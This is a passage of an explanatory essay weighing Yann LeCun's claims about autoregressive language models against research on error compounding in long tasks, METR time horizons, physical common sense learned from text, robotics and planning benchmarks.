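Models can fail at long tasks because they lack knowledge, choose a bad plan or make mistakes in carrying out a good one. To isolate mistakes in execution, Sinha and colleagues supplied both the knowledge and the plan. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If the words named were "apple" (12), "river" (−40) and "stone" (7), in that order, the correct totals would be 12, −28 and −21.

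One study tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to give a running total without writing any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models stayed correct for many more turns than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

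The models fell short partly because their accuracy dropped from turn to turn. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The drop therefore meant that the models made new mistakes more often as the task went on.

One possible cause was the length of the text. Another was that the text contained the models' own earlier mistakes, and the models continued the pattern. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of a model's answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length did some harm. But accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they called self-conditioning.

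Models with over 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 if the record of earlier turns contained no mistakes, so scale largely solved the problem of length over 100 turns. Inserted errors still made these models less accurate, an effect called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues also found this effect in more realistic tests of agents, such as shopping on a simulated website.

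LeCun's supporter in the 2023 online discussion claimed that e, the chance of error at each step, rises as a model continues its own text. Self-conditioning is good evidence for this claim, which holds for models that answer immediately.

Qwen3's reasoning models did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation, and because the program deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning training. Asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

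### How many steps in one answer

In the turn-by-turn test, the researchers prompted the model after every step. They also gave models a whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list for which a model gave the right total at least 80% of the time. The last column of this table gives the error rate per step that LeCun's formula would imply for that length:

| Model | Steps in one answer at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
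|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, without working | fewer than 4 | over 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | under 0.22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |

DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version built on the same base, completed over a hundred. All the models in the table are autoregressive, and the implied error rates of those listed below DeepSeek-V3 differ by a factor of about 20.

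An implied error rate counts only the mistakes that a model failed to correct before giving its total, so it is close to LeCun's e if e means the chance of an unrecoverable error. Accuracy still falls as lists get longer. If its error rate stayed the same on longer lists, GPT-5 would add 22,000 numbers correctly about one time in ten.

Adding a list of numbers is also easier than many long tasks, because a model can add them in any order or in groups. Sinha and colleagues note that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real work, where the plan may change.

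### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, researchers mostly from the AI lab of Cognizant, an IT services company, used a small language model to complete a task of over a million steps without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. When models had to write out the whole list of moves themselves, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate dropped to zero with more disks.

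Meyerson and colleagues instead called the model separately for every move. Each prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, replied with the next move and the resulting position, which a program copied into the prompt for the next call. No call included the history of the task, so the prompt could not grow longer or fill with old mistakes over a long run. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same when the researchers added disks.

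Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would make a million correct moves in a row practically impossible. The program therefore asked the model for each move several times, until one answer was ahead of every other by three votes. Three identical answers settled the matter at once. If the answers were A, A, B, A and A, then A won after the fifth. When each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

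pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, and the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model consistently made the same mistake in a certain position, voting would confirm it. In two separate test runs on 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong in both, but one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such answers were more often wrong and that repeated calls could then make the same error.

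The experiment shows that a system built around an unreliable autoregressive model can be extremely reliable, but not that the model could have written a million moves in one long answer. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and a program counted the votes. Voting by exact match also works only if correct answers look the same, which is true of moves in a puzzle but not of paragraphs in an essay.

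### Time horizons

Real work doesn't divide into equal steps, so the independent evaluator METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The horizon refers to human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a two-hour task.

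Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. Horizons at both levels had been doubling about every seven months.

Toby Ord of Oxford University proposed a simple explanation for these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing during each minute of work that a person would need for the task. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

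P(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This works like radioactive decay, with h as the agent's half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it.

Ord's formula is LeCun's with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. This partly supports LeCun, because the agents' success fell roughly exponentially as tasks got longer even though they could run their programs and read error messages, but it doesn't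 show whether autoregression was the cause.

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, though he noted that averaging people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

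### Later tests of the half-life

METR's results for newer models fit the half-life less well. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which under a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), so GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than its half-life implied.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, κ, for how the hazard changes:

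P(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, the hazard declines as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the two formulas give:

| Length of task | Success with constant hazard | Success with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% |
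| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 3% |

Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' hazard rate, their chance of failing at each point in a task, is probably not constant. On this view, LeCun's formula understates agents' chances of success on long tasks and overstates them on short ones.

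The hazard rate measured across many tasks can decline even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, that half are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and that the hazard is constant within each task. The agent would complete about 74% of 20-minute tasks. A single half-life fitted to that figure would predict 16% success on two-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 44% of them, because it would still complete most of the easy ones.

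METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at each task had an independent 50% chance of success, an agent would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of tasks. Much of the decline with length therefore comes from tasks that a given model reliably cannot do, which the argument that small random errors compound does not explain.

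Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve alone cannot show that the hazard declines within tasks, and then used repeated runs to test whether it changes. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as to complete a two-hour task of similar difficulty once. If two successes in a row on the one-hour task are more common than one success on the two-hour task, the hazard must be rising.

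Zhao found signs of a rising hazard in each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, and in three of the five models for which the newer data allowed the same comparison. On only the tasks for which METR had measured human times, none of the ten strongest models in the newer data showed a clear rise. No model showed a clear decline in any of the main analyses. The method depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as that tasks of different lengths have a similar mix of difficulty. A rising hazard could mean that errors compound, or that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs to do the task.

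Separate evidence suggests that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. To separate compounding from difficulty, researchers need to test models on the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum.

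### How far the error rate has fallen

In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Even the lower end is more than five times the 59-minute horizon that METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a year earlier. If the chance of failure per minute of human work is constant throughout a task, the increase from 59 minutes to 12 hours means that this chance fell from about 1.2% to 0.1% between the two models.

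METR's tests have since become too easy to measure the best models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The choice of curve also matters more as models solve most of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In November, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

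The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including attempts in which people failed. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

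These results show that e has not been stuck at a level that makes long tasks impossible. A given model's chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake does fall as tasks get longer, and the decline is close to exponential when every step is equally hard and one error ruins the result. The rate of decline varies between models, and developers have lowered it many times over while keeping the models autoregressive. No experiment has shown that they can lower it to zero, but LeCun's practical conclusion requires a lower limit high enough to matter in practice, and the measurements have not found one.

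METR's tasks are tidier than most work because they come with clear instructions and a program can score the results. OpenAI found lower success rates on its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) estimates that when researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. If a typical task in this group takes three hours, the implied half-life rose from about 1.4 to 2.7 hours. The comparison is rough because researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve.

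The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that in an OpenAI study published in September, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The measurements are weakest for work that requires near-perfect reliability. For a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with κ at 0.6 implies about 37 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

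## Whether physical common sense can be learned from text

METR's tasks take place on a computer, so progress on them doesn't test LeCun's other main claim, that text leaves out basic facts about the physical world.

### The object on the table

In January 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. Everybody knows the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and added that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it. He thought Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common-sense facts for computers, was hopeless for the same reason. Fridman suggested that ten million such facts might give a machine a head start. LeCun replied that a cat knows the object will move, and that cats learn such things the way people do.

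The argument assumes that nobody has written the fact down and that a model can learn it only from a text that explains it. Both assumptions are doubtful. Mechanics textbooks explain that friction carries a block along with a moving surface as long as the surface accelerates no faster than μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.8 m/s². If μ is 0.3, an object on a table moves with the table up to about 3 m/s² and starts to slip above that, so the obvious answer holds only for a fairly gentle push. Stories also mention cups that move with their trays and crates that move with their wagons, and a model could generalize from these without reading an explanation.

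Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recalled the prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024) and wrote that GPT-4 could easily reason about such physical interactions a year later. GPT-4 probably did not learn the answer from the podcast, which LeCun and Fridman recorded just after the NeurIPS conference of December 2021. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. But OpenAI also used a small amount of newer data, so the answer could still have been in it.

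GPT-4 is also an imperfect test of learning from text because OpenAI built it to accept images as well as text. Even so, the table example no longer supports LeCun's case. He chose it as a fact that nobody writes down, but it follows from things people often write about. His broader claim, that text omits much of what people know about the physical world, could still be true of facts that are harder to infer.

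### Gears, the North Pole and a car wash

In March 2023 LeCun posted a harder puzzle online. Seven gears stand on axles around a circle, each meshing with its neighbors. If someone turns gear 3 clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn?

Neighboring gears turn in opposite directions. If gear 3 turns clockwise, gear 4 must turn counterclockwise, gear 5 clockwise, gear 6 counterclockwise and gear 7 clockwise. Going the other way around the ring, gear 2 must turn counterclockwise, gear 1 clockwise and gear 7 counterclockwise. Gear 7 cannot turn both ways, so the gears lock. The same happens in any closed ring with an odd number of gears.

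One user reported that GPT-4 solved the puzzle after being told that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AIs like it, and that it should reason carefully, step by step. A single success with a prompt written for this puzzle is weak evidence of reliability, but it does show that GPT-4 could answer correctly in the month of its release.

The puzzle is also a poor test of physical intuition, because a solver can simply label the gears alternately clockwise and counterclockwise. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) found that models which take both pictures and text were highly accurate on gear problems, and better at them than at pulley problems. The paper suggests that gear problems are easier because they reduce to two rules. These rules, that adjacent gears turn in opposite directions and that smaller gears turn faster than larger ones,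 are easy to state in words.

A model can state a correct rule and still apply it to the wrong parts. *Evaluation of Small Vision-Language Models on Qualitative Mechanical Problems* (2026) gives an example from Gemma, a small open model. Two outer wheels, A and B, are each fixed to a smaller gear, and both smaller gears mesh with one in the middle. The smaller gears turn at the same rate, so A and B do too. Gemma correctly noted that the middle gear gives both sides the same speed at the point of contact. But it then applied the rule about large and small gears as if A drove B directly, and concluded that B would turn faster.

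LeCun's North Pole puzzle has a different problem, because its answer depends on how the reader interprets the question. A walker starts at the pole, goes 1 km in a straight line, turns 90 degrees left and walks until passing the starting point. Has the walker covered more than, exactly or less than 2π km, or never come close to the starting point?

If "starting point" means the place where the walker turned, the answer depends on the path. A walker who keeps the pole 1 km to the left follows a circle around it. On a flat surface that circle would be exactly 2π km long, but the Earth's curvature makes it about 0.03 mm shorter, so the answer is "less". Staying on the circle, however, requires constantly veering left. A walker who goes straight ahead follows a great circle, the largest circle that fits on a globe, and returns to the turning place after about 40,000 km, so the answer is "more".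 If the starting point is the pole itself, the walker never passes it on either path. A model's answer therefore reflects its interpretation of the question as much as its grasp of space.

Later failures have involved much simpler situations. IBM describes a viral challenge in which people told chatbots that they had to wash their car and that the car wash was 100 feet away, then asked whether to walk or drive. The chatbots often recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Some skeptics took this as proof that AI is not intelligent, while defenders blamed the wording of the question.

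Missing information can't explain this failure, because people have written a great deal about taking cars to car washes. More likely, the question resembled thousands of others about short distances where walking is the sensible choice, and the models gave the usual advice without checking it against the purpose of the trip. That is a weakness in using knowledge, whereas LeCun's argument concerns knowledge that the models could never have acquired.

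### A child's eyes and a model's library

LeCun compares a model's training text with what a four-year-old has seen, an argument he also used against Adam Brown. The comparison does not depend on any single fact. His figures changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026. The first column below uses his Harvard slides. The second combines two accounts of his 2026 interviews, Gamble's in *AI for the Real World* and one that IT之家 published on November 30.

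| | March 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 terabytes | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 terabytes |
| Optic nerves | 2 million fibers × 10 bytes per second | 2 million fibers × 1 byte per second |
| Vision in 16,000 waking hours | about 1,150 terabytes | about 115 terabytes |
| Vision compared with text | about 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

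LeCun rounded these ratios to "50 times more" in 2024 and to roughly equal in 2026. The change comes partly from larger training sets, but more from his lower estimate of the data rate per nerve fiber. If he had kept the rate of 10 bytes per second, the child would still take in 13 to 19 times as much data as the model. A child overtakes the model after 300 waking hours on the 2024 figures, but only after two or three years on the 2026 figures.

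In both years he said that training on text alone cannot produce human-level AI, though he gave different estimates of how much data children see: 50 times as much as a model reads in one year, and about the same amount in the other. If his conclusion holds under both estimates, it does not depend on the ratio.

Byte counts are a poor measure of what a learner can use. At 2 megabytes per second, an infant looking at an empty room for a minute receives 120 megabytes, nearly all of which repeat what the infant saw a second earlier. Text is repetitive too, but less so. A three-byte token takes up 24 bits, whereas a model with a perplexity of 11.5, as in the kettle example, can encode each token in about 3.5 bits. A fair comparison would remove the predictable part from both sides and then measure how much of the rest helps with the task, because data with no repetition, such as random noise,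 can still teach nothing.

LeCun's own research depends on this distinction, because JEPA leaves out the unpredictable details of a video. On that view, a good learner should ignore most of the bytes in his comparison.

Fridman raised a related objection in the 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, saying that language is already compressed because people put into words what they have learned from experience. LeCun answered that the environment is much richer than anything language can express. He also said that grounding "doesn't need to be physical reality" and could come from a simulation. People who are blind from birth are another difficulty for LeCun's calculation. They receive almost none of the visual data, yet they grow up knowing that objects on a table move when the table does. They learn a great deal through touch and movement, which his calculation leaves out.

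A better argument for LeCun's view is that writers mention unusual events far more often than their real frequency would justify, as Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In the web text they examined, "murdered" appeared more often than "breathed". A learner that took these counts at face value would get a distorted idea of daily life. More text of the same kind would not correct the error, but a few days of watching people would. Researchers have to measure how far models can correct it by inference.

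### What models recover from words

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the vectors that text-only language models such as BERT assign to color words with a standard map of how people see colors, in which colors that look alike lie close together. Although the models had never seen color, the two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree, more closely for warm colors than for cool ones. This supports Ilya Sutskever's remark that a model can learn from text alone that red is closer to orange than to blue.

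Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested more of the senses in *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*. They asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of colors, pitches, tastes and other stimuli were. The models' ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities and reproduced the color wheel, in which violet is next to red even though the two are at opposite ends of the spectrum. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, showed no particular advantage on the visual judgments.

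*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), tested whether text-only models could connect spatial words to a new situation. The researchers gave the models small grids typed out as characters, each with one marked square and a label such as "left". After some examples, the largest version of GPT-3 could label new grids, and could often name a direction that the examples had left out. Smaller models did much worse. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled which words went with which positions, so that the words no longer formed a coherent space. GPT-3 had apparently learned how directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to apply that knowledge to the grids.

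In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark studied Llama 2, another text-only model. They fitted a linear formula that converts the model's internal vector for a place name into a latitude and longitude, then tested it on places they had not used for fitting. The formula located many of them approximately, and it worked better with larger models. Geography is a favorable case, since people often write about which towns are near each other. The result still shows that a network trained to predict words can learn something like a map without being given one.

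Other work has found that the match with human concepts is uneven. In March 2023, xcorr's *Does GPT-4 have common sense?* asked GPT-4 to choose the odd one out among three everyday objects and found that its choices matched people's poorly. Given an aardvark, a branch and an electrical outlet, GPT-4 picked the aardvark because the other two are inanimate, overlooking that aardvarks and branches are both living things. Grouping the objects this way is possible too, so the example is less a mistake about the world than a different judgment of which similarity matters.

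The most systematic evidence on LeCun's side comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2025). Xu and colleagues had language models rate about 4,400 words on the many scales people had used in two large collections of word ratings. Some scales have little to do with the body, such as how pleasant a word's meaning is. Others measure how strongly people experience a thing by smell or touch, or how much they use their hands or feet in connection with it.

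The models' ratings matched people's best on the scales unrelated to the senses, less well on the sensory scales, and least on those concerning bodily action. Models also trained on images matched people's ratings more closely on the visual scales. LeCun's view predicts this pattern, because text is least informative about what people do with their bodies, and adding images helps specifically with vision.

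But this evidence supports a weaker claim than the one about the table, because a model can misjudge how much people associate a word with their feet and still predict correctly what happens when someone kicks a ball. The color and space studies have the opposite limitation, because a model may arrange color words correctly and still fail to predict how paint will look in dim light. Together, these results suggest that text carries much of the structure of the physical world, with large gaps where people act without describing what they do.

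### Tests with pictures and video

Current models take in images as well as text, so tests of their physical understanding no longer show what a model can learn from text alone. They do test whether adding vision to a token predictor is enough, which LeCun doubted. In 2024 he told Fridman that vision extensions to language models were "basically hacks", because developers had not trained them on video.

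Developmental psychologists study infants' physical knowledge by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and checking whether they look longer. LeCun's Harvard slides include a timeline by the psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux that places several expectations about the physical world, including object permanence, in roughly the first year of life. Dupoux, LeCun and their colleagues adapted the method to machines in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025). The researchers give a model two clips that differ only in that one breaks a law of physics, and check which clip the model predicts less accurately.

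V-JEPA, the video model that predicts representations instead of pixels, chose the impossible clip 98% of the time on the IntPhys test. Language models with video input and models that predict pixels scored much closer to chance. A version of V-JEPA trained on only one week of distinct video still did better than chance. These results are the best experimental support for LeCun's preferred design, but the one-week result also weakens his argument about bytes, since a week of video is about 1% of a four-year-old's waking hours.

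A harder test soon reduced V-JEPA's advantage. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, used more complex and realistic computer-generated scenes to test whether models understand that objects persist, keep their shape, move continuously and stay solid. People were nearly perfect, while most models scored about 50%, which is chance. Models trained to predict video also had great difficulty, so the weakness was not specific to language models. These results date from June 2025 and don't cover the much stronger models released since.

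*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, each of which at least one model had previously gotten wrong. The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question. For comparison, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time.

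Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions. This supports LeCun, who has long argued that token predictors are weakest at vision. But misreading a picture is a different problem from not knowing how objects behave, and better vision could fix it without changing how the model generates its answers. The scores also rule out the strongest reading of his claim, that such models would keep failing at what every child knows, since they usually succeed, though less reliably than people.

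### Household robots and learning to drive

For years, LeCun has said in talks that a 10-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but machines can do neither. Each comparison includes a claim about what machines can do and a claim about how fast they learn, and the two claims have fared differently.

The claim about ability has weakened for driving. In the January 2022 interview, LeCun and Fridman agreed that even millions of hours of simulated practice had not taught a car to drive itself properly. Waymo had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a human driver since 2020, and by 2025 it did so in several American cities. In his 2024 slides, LeCun used a stricter standard, "unlimited Level-5 autonomous driving", which means driving anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. Waymo's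 taxis are Level 4 because they operate only within areas the company has prepared for them. They show that machines can drive in ordinary traffic, but they do not meet the Level 5 standard.

Waymo's cars also needed vastly more practice than 20 hours, so the claim about speed of learning still stands. The comparison is less simple than it sounds, though, because a 17-year-old has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours before the first lesson. LeCun agrees, and his point is that the learner already knows how objects move. He wants machines to acquire the same background. In his example, a new driver on a road beside a cliff knows in advance what would happen if the car turned toward the edge, whereas a system that learns purely by trial and error would have to go over the cliff thousands of times.

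The cliff example is a good argument against learning by trial and error from scratch, but a weaker one against language models, which were trained on many accounts of cars going over cliffs and can state the danger without any trials. Text does not provide the skill of steering from camera images many times a second to keep a particular car in its lane. A fair version of the 20-hour test would give a model with broad prior training 20 hours in a car.

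Robotics researchers have been trying this combination of prior knowledge and practice with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, represents each movement as a short string of tokens, so it controls a robot arm by predicting one token at a time, as a chatbot does when it writes a sentence. Its developers trained it on web text and pictures along with recordings of robots. On objects, backgrounds and settings absent from the robot recordings, it succeeded 62% of the time, against 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training. RT-2 therefore learned something useful about handling objects from the web data, although it could make only the kinds of movement in the robot recordings.

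Robots have also improved at household work. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot running its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had not trained. The company acknowledged that the robot still made mistakes in choosing what to do next and in carrying it out. Tidying an unfamiliar kitchen is close to the chore in LeCun's example, but the robot does it much less reliably than a child who does it every evening.

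Gamble, who discloses that the investment firm Zetta has invested in LeCun's company AMI Labs, describes two obstacles to vision-language-action models. The first is the limited supply of training data. The best recordings come from people steering robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots a company owns and how many hours skilled operators can work. Internet video is far more plentiful, but it doesn't record the forces and joint movements behind each action. The second is that a model trained on one robot arm usually needs considerable adaptation to work on another.

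World models might reduce both problems, because a model that predicts how a glass will fall can learn from any video and does not depend on which robot drops it. Other developers are collecting more data. According to Gamble, the robotics company Generalist trains on about 500,000 hours of everyday physical activity, recorded by devices that people wear. That is about 30 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. If robots trained on this data still learn new chores more slowly than children do, a shortage of experience will no longer be enough to explain the difference, and LeCun's case for a different kind of learning will be stronger.

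LeCun was still comparing robots with 10-year-olds in October 2026. As a description of robots in ordinary homes, this comparison is much harder to dispute than his example of the table. But it does not show that robots fall short because of next-token prediction, since robots built on other principles have not learned to do housework either.

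## Planning, reasoning and mathematics, and whether reasoning models count

LeCun's Harvard slides of March 2024 list reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things that autoregressive models are "not good for". The list is in the present tense, and much of it fairly described that month's models. But he also wrote in the same slides that such models "can not approach human-level intelligence", so he evidently expected the weaknesses to last, and each entry can be treated as a prediction.

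"Reasoning" is the hardest entry to test, because almost any success or failure could count. LeCun was more specific at an event in London the following month, where he said that a model with reasoning would search over possible answers, plan a sequence of actions, and build a mental model of what those actions would do. Planning problems require all three, and a program can check the answers.

### Moving blocks

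LeCun's slides cite *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of test problems, as evidence that the models cannot plan. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the shortest plan has four steps: lift A off B, put A on the table, pick up B, and put B on A. A plan that begins by picking up B fails because A is in the way. In early tests GPT-4 failed most types of Blocksworld task, and *PlanBench* called language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

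OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, less than six months after LeCun's lecture. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The best conventional model at the time, Llama 3.1, solved 62.6% of them. A follow-up, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports that o1 solved 97.8% of the same problems.

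The researchers also disguised the problems by renaming the actions, so that "pick up" became an unrelated verb. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules, but o1's score fell to 52.8%, and to 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. Earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems. On 110 larger Blocksworld problems with the ordinary names, o1's accuracy also fell quickly. The conventional planner Fast Downward solved every disguised problem in about a quarter of a second, while o1-preview took nearly two minutes on average for those with random names.

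LeCun's entry on planning therefore still looked reasonable in early 2025. That February, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* tested twenty models and concluded that they planned poorly and that people should keep using dedicated planning programs.

### Language models against planning programs

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later added models released in 2026. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including elevator control, deliveries by truck and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of over 1,000 steps. Each model received the formal rules, the starting position, the goal, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes.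 It had no tools, and a separate program checked every step of its plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are reasoning models, while GPT-4.1 is not. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's jump in performance over GPT-4.1 to its training on problems that require reasoning.

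Gemini's reasoning could be inspected, and it showed that the model often recognized Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their rules alone, despite the random names. It could therefore draw on what it had read about them. But it never recognized the other four domains, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with the ordinary ones, so familiar words and puzzles can't account for most of its success.

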